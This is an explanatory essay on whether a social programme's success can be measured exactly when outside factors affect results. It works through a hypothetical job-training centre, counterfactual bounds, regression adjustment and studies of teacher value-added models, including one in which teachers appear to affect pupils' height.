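# Can a social objective be measured exactly when outside factors affect the result?

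## What exact measurement of a social objective would mean

A social objective is something an institution or a designer wants to achieve for other people, such as teaching children to read, helping patients recover or getting unemployed adults into steady work. Governments and funders track these objectives with metrics such as exam scores, survival rates or job placements, and use them to judge, reward or steer schools, hospitals and job programmes. But factors outside these institutions' control also affect the metrics. Some writers conclude that nobody can measure success at a social objective exactly. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what they mean by "measure" and "exactly", and on which quantity they have in mind.

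An imaginary job-training centre in a town with one large employer teaches 200 unemployed adults in a year. Six months after the course, 120 of them, or 60%, have jobs. The next year a warehouse opens and the figure rises to 68%, with the same teachers and course. A year later the large employer cuts a shift and the figure falls to 52%. The town council, which pays for the centre, wants to know how well the centre is doing.

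### Three quantities behind one percentage

The council might be asking about the outcome, the share of trainees who found work. This can be measured almost exactly, since staff can telephone 200 people. Most of the remaining difficulty is in defining work, such as whether a ten-hour week counts, or a job that ended after a month. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the international vocabulary of measurement science, calls this definitional uncertainty, the smallest uncertainty anyone can achieve in practice given how much detail the definition contains. A council that writes "at least 16 paid hours a week in the sixth month" reduces this uncertainty, but it still doesn't know whether the centre is any good.

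That requires knowing the centre's contribution, which is the outcome minus what would have happened without the centre. Suppose 45% of the same 200 people would have found work anyway. The contribution is then 15 percentage points, or 30 people. But the 45% is an assumption, and in a real town nobody observes it, because the same people cannot both take the course and not take it.

The council might instead want to know the value of those 30 jobs to society, which depends on wages, how long the jobs last, and whether some of them would otherwise have gone to other residents. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth models the gap between a metric and what people care about with two functions. True utility depends on *n* features of the world, and the proxy depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*. A placement rate that ignores wages is a proxy of this kind. Neth also describes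 proxies that give the right features the wrong weights, and proxies that measure a different feature because it tends to correlate with the one that matters. A count of job interviews might be an example of the latter.

Even a perfect measure of value would be less exact than it sounds. Neth notes that decision theory normally defines a utility function only up to a choice of unit and zero point, so *u* and *au* + *b* (with *a* positive) serve equally well. Celsius temperature also has an arbitrary unit and zero point, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out that an object at 60 degrees is not twice as hot as one at 30. On such a scale, the council could compare the gain from one extra job with the gain from another, but it could not say that the town was twice as well off.

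The argument from external factors is mainly about contribution. The complaint that the placement rate leaves out dignity at work is about value, and data on the local economy will not resolve it.

### The score and its errors

The centre's published score has three parts:

score = contribution + external factors + recording error

or, for short, *S* = *C* + *E* + *R*. Here *E* is the placement rate that the same trainees would have had without the centre. In the first year, 60 = 15 + 45 + 0. If four graduates with jobs fail to answer the telephone and staff count them as jobless, *R* becomes −2 and the score drops to 58. Now suppose that the contribution stays at 15 throughout. The warehouse year is 68 = 15 + 53, and the year of the lost shift is 52 = 15 + 37. The score has swung by 16 points while the centre has done equally well each time.

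For any single year the formula is true by definition, since *E* is whatever the trainees would have achieved without training. But *C* can vary from year to year. A forklift course may add a lot when a warehouse is hiring and almost nothing when nobody is, so the economy can affect *C* as well as *E*.

External factors can also affect the data itself. *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI* (2019) describes a medical case in which insurance, time off work, childcare and biases in diagnosis shaped the data. A model built on that data largely distinguished people who used healthcare from people who did not.

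Whether the local economy is a source of error or part of what the council is measuring depends on what the council wants to know. Metrologists face the same question when they measure a steel rod. JCGM's *2.52 influence quantity* treats the temperature of the micrometer as a disturbance, because it changes the reading without changing the rod, but the temperature of the rod itself can be part of the definition of what is being measured. If the council is interested in the outcome, the warehouse is like the temperature of the rod, because more people really did find work. The same warehouse is a disturbance if the council is interested in the contribution. The 68% figure can therefore be an accurate measurement of the outcome and still be misleading about the contribution.

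Anyone who reads the score as a measure of contribution makes an error of *S* − *C*, which equals *E* + *R*. Trochim's *Measurement Error* divides this kind of error into random and systematic components. JCGM defines random error as the component that varies unpredictably between repetitions, and metrologists generally assume that its average is zero. Random error, or noise, averages out as independent observations accumulate. JCGM defines systematic error, or bias, as the component that stays constant or varies predictably between repetitions. It remains however many observations one collects in the same way.

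At the training centre, noise includes one trainee catching flu on the day of an interview and another having a cousin who happened to know a foreman. If each of 200 trainees independently has a 60% chance of getting a job, the standard error of the placement rate (the typical size of its chance variation) is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 points. With 800 trainees, it is about 1.7. But the warehouse raises everybody's chances together, so the extra eight points would still have been there if the centre had taught 800 people that year.

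Whether an error is systematic or random can depend on the period. The University of Tartu points out in a course on laboratory measurement that many effects that are systematic within a day become random over the long term. Similarly, a shared local economy biases the score within one year but acts more like noise over twenty. However, averaging over many years cancels only the fluctuations in *E*, not its average level. In this example, the average score would approach 60, while the true contribution is 15.

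According to the Tartu course, a reference value is needed to estimate systematic effects but not random ones. The council can therefore judge the noise from the centre's own records, but to judge the bias it needs a figure from outside those records for how the trainees would have fared without the centre's help.

### The argument in numbered steps

With these terms in place, the case against exact measurement runs as follows.

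1. The outcome of a social programme depends partly on external factors.
2. A score built from outcomes therefore contains external factors and recording error as well as the programme's contribution.
3. Nobody can observe the external part by itself, because it is what would have happened without the programme.
4. Every method of estimating the external part leaves some error.
5. Therefore nobody can measure the contribution exactly.
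6. Error in a score does harm once people use the score to rank, pay or optimise.
7. Therefore such scores are unfit for ranking, paying or optimising.

Hardly anyone disputes premises 1 and 2 for job training, but they matter more in some cases than in others. Very few adults who cannot swim would learn within six weeks on their own, so for a six-week swimming course *E* is close to zero and the pass rate nearly equals the course's contribution. Step 5 is also weaker than it looks, because it follows even if the remaining error is a hundredth of a point, which is too small to concern a council. In practice, the size of the error in premise 4 and whether premise 6 is true matter most.

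Ribbonfarm's *Goodhart's Law and Why Measurement is Hard* argues that metrics can never be exactly right, so the pressure they create will always pull a system away from its actual goal. Its main example is the school test. Scores reflect a complicated mix of sociological, psychological, developmental and pedagogical causes, and a teacher can raise them by drilling test technique.

That example combines three separate obstacles: external factors, a vague or disputed goal, and a gamed metric. Better estimates of external factors would not fix the other two. Even if the town's economy never changed and everyone knew *E* exactly, councillors could still disagree about whether the centre exists to fill vacancies or to start careers, and its staff could still turn away applicants who looked hard to place. And even with a precise goal and honest staff, the council would not know how many trainees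 would have found work anyway.

### Goodhart's law and optimization by proxy

Much of the argument's popularity comes from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less useful once people use it as a target. The law is named after Charles Goodhart, an adviser to the Bank of England who wrote on economic regulation in 1975. In a common account of the mechanism, superiors want a goal *G* that they cannot easily specify, so they set a simpler target *G\** that has so far correlated with *G*. Subordinates then look for every way to raise *G\**, and those who pursue only *G\** get ahead of those who pursue both. The correlation weakens until *G\** is a poor indicator of *G*.

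In 2010, writers on rationality extended the idea to algorithms under the name "optimization by proxy". When a quality is hard to measure, an algorithm with limited computing power relies on a property that usually accompanies it and is easier to compute. The standard example was PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, which treated links from highly ranked pages as a sign of quality. This worked well while site owners linked to what they found useful. Once owners understood that links brought visitors, some of them built "link farms", pages that existed only to link to other pages, which added links without adding quality.

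A rejoinder from the same discussion deserves more attention than it usually gets. Any search engine infers quality from evidence, and so does any human reader. Nobody, with any amount of computing power, can just look at the quality of a page. "Getting rid of the proxy" can only mean gathering more and different evidence and reasoning better from it. In the language of probability, the engine wants the chance of high quality given the rank, and Bayes' rule supplies it:

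P(quality | rank) = P(rank | quality) × P(quality) / P(rank)

P(quality) is the share of good pages among all pages, and in a social system that share changes as people react to the ranking.

I think the rejoinder succeeds against one version of the argument.

A quantity can be measurable even if it has to be inferred from evidence. We infer temperature, for example, from the height of a column of liquid in a thermometer. This argument does not address link farms, which manipulate PageRank. But the training centre's score can mislead even when nobody cheats, so PageRank is a poor illustration of that problem.

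### Measurement as the reduction of uncertainty

Metrologists gave up on exact measurement some time ago. *The evaluation of uncertainties* (de Courtenay and Grégis, 2017) traces the change to the difficulty of judging a result against a true value that cannot be known. In JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), a measurement produces an estimate of the true value and a statement of its uncertainty, the doubt that remains after measuring, for use in making decisions. This definition of measurement also covers properties of processes and events, so it does not in principle exclude a training course.

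Douglas Hubbard, a consultant on business decisions, makes the same argument to managers. He defines measurement as a "quantitatively expressed reduction of uncertainty based on one or more observations", as quoted in *'How to Measure Anything' by Douglas W. Hubbard* (2015), a set of notes on his book. In *Explaining ‘How to Measure Anything’* (2014), an article in the magazine Analytics, Hubbard and Douglas Samuelson claim they have never met anything truly immeasurable. Their examples of what Hubbard's firm has measured include drought resilience in the Horn of Africa and the risk of a mine flooding.

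Suppose the centre costs 400,000 a year and the council values each additional job at 20,000. The centre pays for itself if it adds 20 jobs, which is a contribution of 10 points. An estimate of 15 points, give or take 4, is inexact, but the whole range from 11 to 19 is above the break-even point, so the council can renew the contract. If the estimate is 15 points, give or take 10, more information could change the decision and is worth paying something for.

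Hubbard and Samuelson also report that in more than 80 analyses of major decisions, clients had almost never been measuring what they most needed to know. This evidence comes from the customers of a firm that sells such analyses, so it is weak support for a general rule, but it is easy to imagine the same pattern at the centre. Staff might telephone graduates a second time to reduce the recording error by half a point, while nobody spends anything on estimating *E*, which the council may be wrong about by 20 points.

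On this view, a social objective can be measured even if it can't be measured exactly, but people who publish scores need to report more than they usually do. JCGM warns against leaving out any source that contributes meaningfully to the uncertainty, and the local economy is the largest such source when measuring the centre's contribution. An annual report that gives only "60%" as evidence of the centre's merit doesn't meet that standard. Worse, a narrow margin that covers only the noise can leave the council more confident and further from the truth than it was before anyone collected data. Ribbonfarm also cautions that good enough measurement can cost more than it brings in, and that finding out whether it does takes a fairly complex calculation.

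Hubbard's case is also strongest when someone is making a single decision and only wants to know the answer. Premise 6 concerns scores that people rank by, pay for or optimise, and the effect of error on those uses depends on the form the error takes. *Constructing Goodhart* relays the point that if a proxy is the goal plus unrelated noise of roughly constant size, choosing the highest score is still the best policy. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the result depends on how often very large gaps between measure and goal occur. When the distribution of those gaps has a long tail, optimising the measure can work against the goal.

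## Why an outcome does not reveal its cause

According to premise 3, nobody can observe how the centre's trainees would have done without it. Statisticians state this claim more exactly, which makes it easier to see where it stops being true.

### Two outcomes for every trainee

Suppose a trainee, Anna, finished the course and has a job six months later. In a framework that statisticians usually credit to Donald Rubin, Anna has two potential outcomes. *Y*(1) is her outcome if she takes the course, and *Y*(0) is her outcome if she doesn't. Each equals 1 if she has a job and 0 if she doesn't. The effect of the course on Anna is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0). We know her *Y*(1) is 1. If her *Y*(0) is also 1, the course had no effect on whether she has a job.

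Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave this obstacle its usual name, the fundamental problem of causal inference. Nobody can observe both potential outcomes for the same person, so nobody can observe the effect on that person. One of his examples is a fourth-grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. Her teachers will see her test score at the end, but never the score she would have had on the standard programme. A textbook section, *8.2 Problem of causal inference*, calls this a missing-data problem, because at least half of the information needed to calculate individual effects is absent.

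Holland also stressed that an effect is always relative to an alternative. The centre contributes 15 points compared with the council doing nothing. If the council would otherwise spend the money on wage subsidies that would have got 55% into work, the centre contributes only 5 points. The council has to choose the alternative before anyone can try to measure the contribution.

With two potential outcomes each, the 200 trainees fall into four groups.

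| | Would have found work anyway | Would not have found work |
|---|---|---|
| Has a job after the course (120 people) | No effect | Helped |
| Has no job after the course (80 people) | Harmed | No effect |

The council can see each trainee's row but not their column. The centre's contribution is the number of people it helped minus the number it harmed, divided by 200.

### Two towns with the same records

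In each of two hypothetical towns, a centre trained 200 people and placed 120 of them (60%) in jobs. In the first town, 100 (50%) would have found work anyway, so the centre raised the number employed by 20, or 10 percentage points. In the second, 130 (65%) would have found work anyway, so the centre lowered the number employed by 10, or 5 percentage points. A course can reduce employment if, for example, trainees stop applying for jobs while they are in class and the vacancies have been filled by the time they finish.

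The two councils hold identical records, with 120 people in work and 80 out of work. Any calculation from these records will give the same answer for both towns, so it must be wrong for at least one of them. Economists call this a failure of identification. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines a quantity as partially identified if the observed data are compatible with more than one value of it.

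Training more people would not help. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) traces the formal distinction between this problem and ordinary sampling error to a 1949 paper by the economist Tjalling Koopmans. Koopmans imagined researchers who already know the full probability distribution of their observations, which no finite sample could give them. Whatever they still cannot work out is a problem of identification.

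With such knowledge, the two towns' councils would know that the placement rate was exactly 60%, but not how many trainees would have found work anyway. The contribution could still be +10 or −5 percentage points. Manski concludes that only better data can reduce problems of this kind.

### What the records imply without assumptions

The records still rule out some possible effects. In 1990 Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, published a method for calculating how much they rule out. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) describes the method for yes-or-no outcomes. The method keeps everything the data show and sets each unknown quantity first to its lowest logically possible value and then to its highest.

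For the centre, the unknown is the share of trainees who would have found work without the course, which must be between 0% and 100%. If it is 0%, all 120 people with jobs have them because of the course, and the contribution is 60 − 0 = +60 percentage points. If it is 100%, all 80 jobless people would have had work without the course, and the contribution is 60 − 100 = −40 points. Without further assumptions, the average effect on the trainees could be anywhere from −40 to +60 points.

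Before anyone telephoned the trainees, this range was 200 points wide, from −100 to +100. It is now 100 points wide. *A First Course in Causal Inference* describes the same halving for average effects in general and adds that such bounds are often of little practical interest, because they often include zero. The range for the effect on trainees always includes zero, because it runs from *p* − 100 to *p*, where *p* is the placement rate. Even a centre that placed all of its trainees could not prove from its own records that it had helped any of them.

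The outcome is much easier to measure than the contribution because less of the data is missing. Suppose four of the 200 trainees don't answer the telephone and 116 of the others have jobs. By the same method, the placement rate is between 58%, if none of the four is working, and 60%, if all of them are. Manski shows that the width of such a range equals the share of outcomes that are missing, here 4 out of 200, or 2 points. With a complete count, the width is zero. For the contribution, the outcome without the course is missing for all 200 trainees, so the width is 100 points.

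Sampling error widens the range further if the council treats its 200 trainees as a random sample of the people the centre might train. A 95% margin then extends the range to about −47 to +67, or about −41 to +61 with 20,000 trainees. A larger sample shrinks the margin towards zero but doesn't narrow the original 100-point range.

### The price of a narrower range

To narrow the range, the council has to make assumptions or find other data. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting how much each added assumption narrows the range, so readers can see which part of a conclusion comes from the data. The centre's report might look like this:

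| What the council assumes | Average effect on the first year's trainees, in points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −40 to +60 |
| The contribution was the same in all three years | −32 to +52 |
| The course never costs anyone a job | 0 to +60 |
| Between 35% and 55% would have found work anyway | +5 to +25 |
| Exactly 45% would have found work anyway | +15 |

The second row uses the other two years. A placement rate of 68% gives a range of −32 to +68, and one of 52% gives −48 to +52. If the centre's contribution never changed, it must lie in all three ranges, so it is between −32 and +52. Manski gives a similar example with three doctors whose patients' chances of survival lie between 0.4 and 0.7, 0.2 and 0.6, and 0.5 and 1. If all three groups of patients have the same chance, it must be between 0.5 and 0.6. The narrowest range, 0.4 to 0.7, does not affect this answer. The example of the forklift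 course makes it doubtful that the centre's contribution stayed the same.

The third row assumes that *Y*(1) is at least as large as *Y*(0) for every trainee, which economists call monotone treatment response. Anyone who is jobless after the course would then have been jobless without it, so the "harmed" group is empty and only the 120 people with jobs remain in doubt. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) advises researchers to drop an assumption if the observed data count against it. The placement records cannot count against this assumption, because any placement rate is compatible with a course that harmed no one. But if staff remember trainees who turned down job offers to finish the course, the council should go back to −40.

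For the fourth row the council needs data from outside the centre, perhaps the employment office's figures for other unemployed adults in the town. Using these figures requires another assumption, that the trainees resemble those adults. People who sign up for a course may be keener than people who don't. Suppose that 45% of the trainees would have found work anyway, but only 40% of the other unemployed adults do. Comparing the two groups then shows a 20-point difference, of which 15 points are the centre's contribution and 5 come from who signed up. Holland calls the 20-point figure the prima facie effect, and in general it differs from the true effect.

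Manski calls the trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility, meaning that stronger assumptions make an inference less credible. A council that reports "+15 points" but doesn't say where the 45% came from is making the strongest assumption in the table without disclosing it.

An assumption can greatly narrow the range of effects consistent with the same data. Lee and Weidner (2021), in *Bounding Treatment Effects by Pooling Limited Information across Observations*, reanalysed the records of 5,735 critically ill patients. Doctors had measured the heart function of 2,184 of them with a catheter within 24 hours of admission. In one version of the calculation, Manski's bounds put the catheter's effect on these patients' 30-day survival between −66 and +31 percentage points. Lee and Weidner then assumed that among patients alike on 72 recorded characteristics, the choice of who got a catheter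 was as good as random. Their preferred range narrowed to between −7.7 and −3.9 points, so the procedure appears to have reduced these patients' survival.

Both calculations used the same numbers of patients and deaths. Almost all of the gain in precision came from the assumption, which Lee and Weidner adopted to illustrate their method. They mention other economists' concern that the two groups of patients may have differed in ways nobody recorded. If doctors used catheters on patients who looked sicker than their charts suggested, the narrow range could be wrong, though the wide one would still be right.

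### When exact measurement is possible

It may still sometimes be possible to measure a contribution exactly. Holland emphasized the word "observe" when he stated his fundamental problem, and people can sometimes know an outcome they have not observed.

The simplest case is an objective defined as a count. If the council only wants 200 adults to complete the centre's safety course, it can count certificates, and it knows that nobody would have completed that course without the centre. The same is true of vaccinations given at a clinic, but their count doesn't show how many more children in the town were vaccinated because of the clinic, since some parents would otherwise have gone to another doctor.

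This kind of exactness is easy to achieve, so a council may be tempted to replace the objective it cares about with one it can count. Manski quotes the statistician John Tukey: "Far better an approximate answer to the right question" than an exact answer to the wrong one. But some objectives are themselves counts, and the argument that external factors prevent exact measurement fails for them.

Holland's example of a closed system with known mechanics is a light switch. He flicks it, the light comes on, and he is confident that the room would otherwise have stayed dark. He assumes that the room's state without the flick doesn't depend on when he looks, which he calls temporal stability, and that having watched the dark room doesn't change how it behaves afterwards, which he calls causal transience. If the light had been going on and off by itself all evening, he would no longer be sure. Laboratory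 scientists often rely instead on unit homogeneity, the assumption that two carefully prepared specimens would respond identically, so one can stand in for the other.

Job training violates all of these assumptions. The labour market changes from year to year, six months of unemployment can change a person's later prospects, and no two trainees are interchangeable. A few social questions are closer to the light switch example. If a benefit is calculated from recorded income by a published formula, the council can apply a new formula to last year's records and work out to the penny how much each payment would change. It can't calculate exactly how many recipients will look for work as a result, because no formula determines that.

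Holland notes that even in the laboratory, a scientist cannot test such assumptions directly and so can never be absolutely certain of them. The measurement is exact only if the assumptions hold, a condition most people would accept for a light switch.

In a computer simulation, researchers can run the same case twice, once with treatment and once without. Lee and Weidner simulated 1,000 people at a time and generated both outcomes for each person. They subtracted one from the other to find the treatment's effect, and checked other methods against the result. They call this calculation an "infeasible oracle" because no study of real people could do it. In one simulation, certain kinds of people always received the treatment, so there were no similar untreated people to compare them with. A standard method that matches each treated person with the most similar untreated one then had a median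 error of about −12 points, which researchers would not have seen in a real study.

Rerunning a simulated town with and without its training centre would likewise give the centre's exact contribution, provided both runs used the same random draws. Designers of AI systems can sometimes compute a reward this way. But the result is exact only for the simulated town. To apply it to the real town, the council would need to know that the simulated employers and job-seekers behave like the real ones, and if it knew that much, it would have little need for the simulation to work out the centre's contribution.

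Step 5 of the argument is therefore too general. It holds for programmes like the training centre, where the counterfactual depends on many people's choices, which nobody can rerun.

### Credible assumptions and what they leave open

Even for the training centre, a range of −40 to +60 may seem needlessly wide. Nobody who has visited the centre believes that it ruined the prospects of 80 people, and ignoring well-supported beliefs is not obviously more scientific than using them. The philosopher Kyle Stanford, whom Manski quotes, reports that most thinkers see no reason to believe as little as they can.

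Some assumptions are also very well supported. If the centre had more applicants than places and drew lots, luck alone would decide who got in, and the applicants who lost would show how the winners would have fared without a place. Holland concludes that people can estimate the average effect wherever they can randomise, and with high accuracy in a large population. Manski accepts that when everyone complies and researchers trace every outcome, it is highly credible to assume that the counterfactual outcomes are missing at random. The fundamental problem therefore does not imply that nothing can be known about a programme's effect.

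However, randomisation identifies only an average effect. Suppose a perfect trial showed that 60% of the 200 trainees find work with the course and 45% without it. The course might have helped 30 people and harmed nobody, or helped 110 and harmed 80, since both give a net gain of 30 jobs. The average may be enough for a council that only wants to know whether to keep the centre open, but, as Holland points out about averages in general, it may be irrelevant to a trainee deciding whether to enrol.

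The difference also matters if the council wants to choose who takes the course. Manski (1993), in *The Mixing Problem in Program Evaluation*, asked what evidence from programmes that treat everyone alike can reveal about programmes that treat people differently. The trial would give the same results in both towns, but the effect of choosing trainees could be very different. In the town where the course helps 110 people and harms 80, caseworkers who always chose correctly could get all 200 people into work, while those who always chose wrongly would get only 10 into work. In the town where it helps 30 and harms nobody, no choice of trainees could get more than 120 people into work.

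Sometimes a credible assumption lets researchers identify the effect on a different group from the one the council asked about. Suppose the council invites randomly chosen residents, and some attend only because they were invited. With a few further assumptions, researchers can estimate the average effect on those people, called the local average treatment effect. Economists who favour such methods speak of a "credibility revolution". Manski objects that they have changed the question to one they can answer, and he denies that local effects are relevant to policy. His denial seems too strong, since a council deciding whether to send more invitations might want to know almost exactly this effect. But his objection is fair if the council wants to know the effect on all 200 trainees.

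When effects differ between people, an instrument (a factor, like the random invitation, that affects who takes part) is not enough to determine the average effect on all participants. *Going beyond LATE* (Chen, Flores and Flores-Lagunes, 2016) therefore calculates upper and lower bounds on this effect for Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people. It narrows the bounds with assumptions about which groups would do better on average.

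Even when an assumption identifies exactly the right effect, people still have to estimate it from a limited number of cases. In *ATbounds*, a guide to their software, Lee and Weidner use data from the National Supported Work Demonstration, an American temporary-employment programme that assigned applicants at random in the 1970s. They count people as employed if they had any earnings in 1978, and the 95% interval for the programme's effect on employment runs from 1 to 14 percentage points. When they replace the randomly chosen comparison group with people from a national survey, and allow for the possibility that some participants have no counterpart in it, the interval runs from −35 to +31 points. Manski's bounds are wider still.

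Randomisation thus gave a far more precise answer than the survey could. But the town's centre needs to add 10 points to pay for itself, so a council with an interval of 1 to 14 points would still not know whether to renew the contract.

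## Adjusting results statistically for external factors

A council that has no randomly chosen comparison group may still have data on people who never took the course. The employment office in the centre's town records how long each unemployed adult has been out of work, what qualifications they have and whether they find a job. The council can use these records to predict how each trainee would have fared without the course, then subtract the predictions from the actual results and credit the centre with the difference. Economists call this regression adjustment, and in medicine it is usually called risk adjustment or case-mix adjustment.

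### Predict, subtract, average

Comparing the centre's trainees directly with the town's other unemployed adults, 40% of whom found work, put the centre's effect at 20 points instead of the true 15. Suppose the office's records also show that 55% of adults who have been out of work for less than six months find a job, compared with 25% of those out of work for longer, and that the two groups are the same size. The centre's trainees are more employable on average, because 120 are short-term unemployed and 80 are long-term. The council can adjust for this in three steps.

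1. It gives each trainee a predicted chance of finding work, 0.55 or 0.25.
2. It subtracts the prediction from the result, which is 1 for a job and 0 for none. A short-term unemployed trainee who found work gets +0.45, and a long-term unemployed trainee who didn't gets −0.25.
3. It averages these differences over all 200 trainees. The predictions add up to 66 + 20 = 86 jobs and the trainees found 120, so the average difference is 34/200, or 17 points.

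Real models use many more characteristics, and regression finds the weights that best fit the recorded results, but the arithmetic is the same.

The answer of 17 is closer to the true 15 than the direct comparison was. The last two points come from something the office doesn't record, such as how keen the trainees were. In the notation used earlier, with *Ê* for the predicted placement rate,

remainder = *S* − *Ê* = *C* + (*E* − *Ê*) + *R*

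Anything the prediction misses therefore counts as the centre's contribution. If the council keeps using the first year's figures when the warehouse opens, the prediction stays at 43% while the placement rate rises to 68%, so the centre appears to contribute 25 percentage points. Fresh figures for the town's other unemployed adults would correct most of this error, because the warehouse hires them too, but figures from a distant county would not.

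Adjusting for everything on file can remove part of the real contribution. Suppose 50 trainees earn a forklift licence on the course, and the office's records show that a licence raises the chance of a job by 20 points. If the council treats licences as background, it predicts ten more jobs, the remainder falls from 17 points to 12, and the centre loses credit for helping its trainees earn licences. The usual remedy is to adjust only for characteristics that were fixed before the programme began. This is harder to do for a school, because last year's test scores are background for this year's teacher but partly the result of the school's own work.

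When analysts fit a model to the results of the same institutions they want to judge, the differences between the actual and predicted results average about zero. A score of +5 then means that an institution did five points better than a typical institution with similar people. It doesn't show how those people would have done without any institution. The council could learn that its centre does better than other centres and still not know whether any of them is worth paying for.

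### Value-added scores for teachers

Value-added models apply this method to teachers. In the basic version,

this year's score = α × (last year's score) + β × + *u* + *e*

where α and β are weights estimated from the data, *u* is the teacher's effect and *e* covers everything else that affects the individual pupil. A teacher's value-added is, roughly, the average amount by which her pupils beat their predictions. If pupils with Maria's past score and background usually get 70 and Maria gets 74, she adds four points to her teacher's total before averaging.

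Researchers usually report teacher effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. Bitler, Corcoran and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher Effects on Student Achievement and Height*, put the usual range of published estimates at 0.10 to 0.30, meaning that a teacher one standard deviation better than average raises her pupils' scores by that fraction of a standard deviation. They also note that once a model includes last year's score, the choice of other background data changes teachers' rankings only modestly. Adding a separate term for each school changes the rankings more. It removes outside influences that the whole school shares, but also real differences in the average quality of schools' teachers, so school districts rarely use it.

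The method's main weakness is that schools don't assign pupils to teachers at random. Rothstein (2010), in *Teacher Quality in Educational Production*, devised a test based on the fact that a fifth-grade teacher cannot affect what a child learned in fourth grade. If a model attributes fourth-grade progress to fifth-grade teachers, its estimates must be reflecting how the school formed its classes. Rothstein tested three widely used types of model on data from North Carolina, and all three failed, showing large apparent effects of fifth-grade teachers on fourth-grade gains.

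This could matter a lot for an individual teacher. Suppose a principal gives one teacher the children who did unexpectedly badly last year, perhaps because several were ill during the test. Their scores will tend to recover whoever teaches them, and a model that adjusts only for last year's score will attribute the recovery to her. But when a model fails Rothstein's test, the failure does not show how large the bias is. If the principal sorts pupils purely by last year's score and the model includes that score, next year's teacher can be correlated with past progress without biasing her own result. Bitler and colleagues mention several later papers that questioned the robustness of Rothstein's test.

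Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I*, looked for bias differently, by examining what happens to a school's results when its teachers change. Suppose a grade has three classes of equal size, and a new teacher's record elsewhere puts her 0.3 standard deviations above the colleague she replaces. If the scores measure real contributions, the average for the whole grade should rise by 0.1 standard deviations. If half of her advantage came from being given easier pupils, it should rise by only 0.05. Because the test uses the average for the whole grade, it doesn't matter which children the principal puts in her class.

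The economists also used parents' characteristics left out of the value-added models to check whether better-off children had higher-scoring teachers in ways the models missed. In the 2014 version of the paper, which uses school-district and tax records for more than one million children, they conclude that models controlling for prior test scores forecast teachers' impact with little bias. Two experiments support this conclusion. Kane and Staiger randomly assigned teachers to classrooms within Los Angeles schools and found that existing value-added scores were generally unbiased predictors of the results. The larger Measures of Effective Teaching project replicated this finding.

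The evidence from staff changes depends on the pupils staying much the same when the staff change. If a school attracts a strong teacher in the same year that wealthier families move into the area, the test will attribute the effects of both changes to the teacher. Chetty's team and Rothstein published opposing papers on the staff-change evidence in 2017 and, according to Bitler and colleagues, differed on how much any such bias matters. The randomised experiments are more convincing on this point, but they covered only certain schools, and experiments within schools can't show whether comparisons between schools are fair.

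Researchers also disagree about whether the scores measure lasting effects. In a companion paper, Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff linked teachers' value-added to their pupils' adult outcomes, including earnings. If that link is causal, the models measure more than skill at drilling children for a test. Rothstein had concluded in a 2010 article that the measured effects of individual teachers fade very quickly and are at best weakly related to their long-run effects.

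Even an unbiased score can be too noisy to use. A fifth-grade class has about 20 pupils, so a few lucky or unlucky children can change its average a lot. Schochet and Chiang (2010), in *Error Rates for Measuring Teacher and School Performance Using Value-Added Models*, derived formulas for how often this noise would cause common rating schemes to misclassify upper elementary teachers. In the journal version, *What Are Error Rates for Classifying Teacher and School Performance*, they estimate that comparisons of a teacher with the average have an error rate of about 35% with one year of data and 25% with three, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Their overall rates of false positives and false negatives were lower, at 10% and 20%.

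So a model can be nearly unbiased for teachers in general, as the staff-change evidence suggests, and still be wrong about many individual teachers. A researcher studying whether teachers matter can average out these errors over thousands of teachers, but a principal deciding whether to dismiss one teacher can't.

### Teachers who appear to make children taller

Bitler and colleagues tried the models on pupils' height, which teachers cannot plausibly affect. New York City's public schools measure height every year as part of a fitness assessment. The researchers took a panel of more than 360,000 fourth- and fifth-graders from 2007 to 2010 and replaced test scores with height in several commonly used models. The city's education department had used the same kind of data to evaluate its maths and English teachers.

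A fourth-grade teacher one standard deviation above average appeared to add 0.22 standard deviations to her pupils' height, or about two-thirds of an inch. The average fifth-grader had grown 2.5 inches since fourth grade. In the same model, the effects were 0.29 standard deviations for maths and 0.26 for English. Adding a term for each school reduced the height effect only to 0.16 or 0.17.

One possible explanation was that schools group children in some way connected with growth, but there was little sign of this. More than 60% of schools had classes that differed systematically in their pupils' earlier maths scores, while only 10% or 11% had classes that differed in earlier height, where chance alone would produce about 5%. The correlation between a teacher's apparent effects on height in one year and the next was also close to zero or slightly negative, compared with 0.44 to 0.59 for maths.

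The apparent effects could also have come from chance in which children were assigned to which class. To check this, the researchers reassigned the pupils to teachers at random 499 times and recalculated the effects each time. Random assignment also produced apparent effects on height, but in 95% of the shuffles of fourth-graders their spread was no more than 0.06, compared with 0.22 in the real data. Most of the apparent effect must therefore have come from something that pupils in the same class shared. For example, if a gym teacher measured one class with their shoes on, the whole class would appear taller, and measuring more children from that class would not reduce the error.

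Like the local economy at the training centre, errors of this kind bias one year's score but average out over many years. Some models therefore use several years of data and include only the differences between teachers that persist from one class to the next. When Bitler and colleagues fitted such models, teachers' estimated effect on height fell to zero in most versions. In one version, which allows a teacher's effectiveness to drift over time, it was between 0.03 and 0.06, no more than random assignment had produced. The effects on maths and English also shrank, but remained between about 0.09 and 0.20.

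In Brookings' *Can a teacher really impact student height?*, the researchers reject the conclusion some people drew from their study, that no value-added model works. They point out that the more sophisticated models used in research correctly showed no effect on height. They criticize the simpler models many school districts use, in which a chance event in one classroom can look like good or bad teaching.

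The good news for the multi-year models is also limited. Most schools sorted pupils by maths scores and very few by height, so height is a poor test for the bias that worried Rothstein. A model could correctly show no effect on height and still produce too high a rating for a maths teacher who was given promising pupils.

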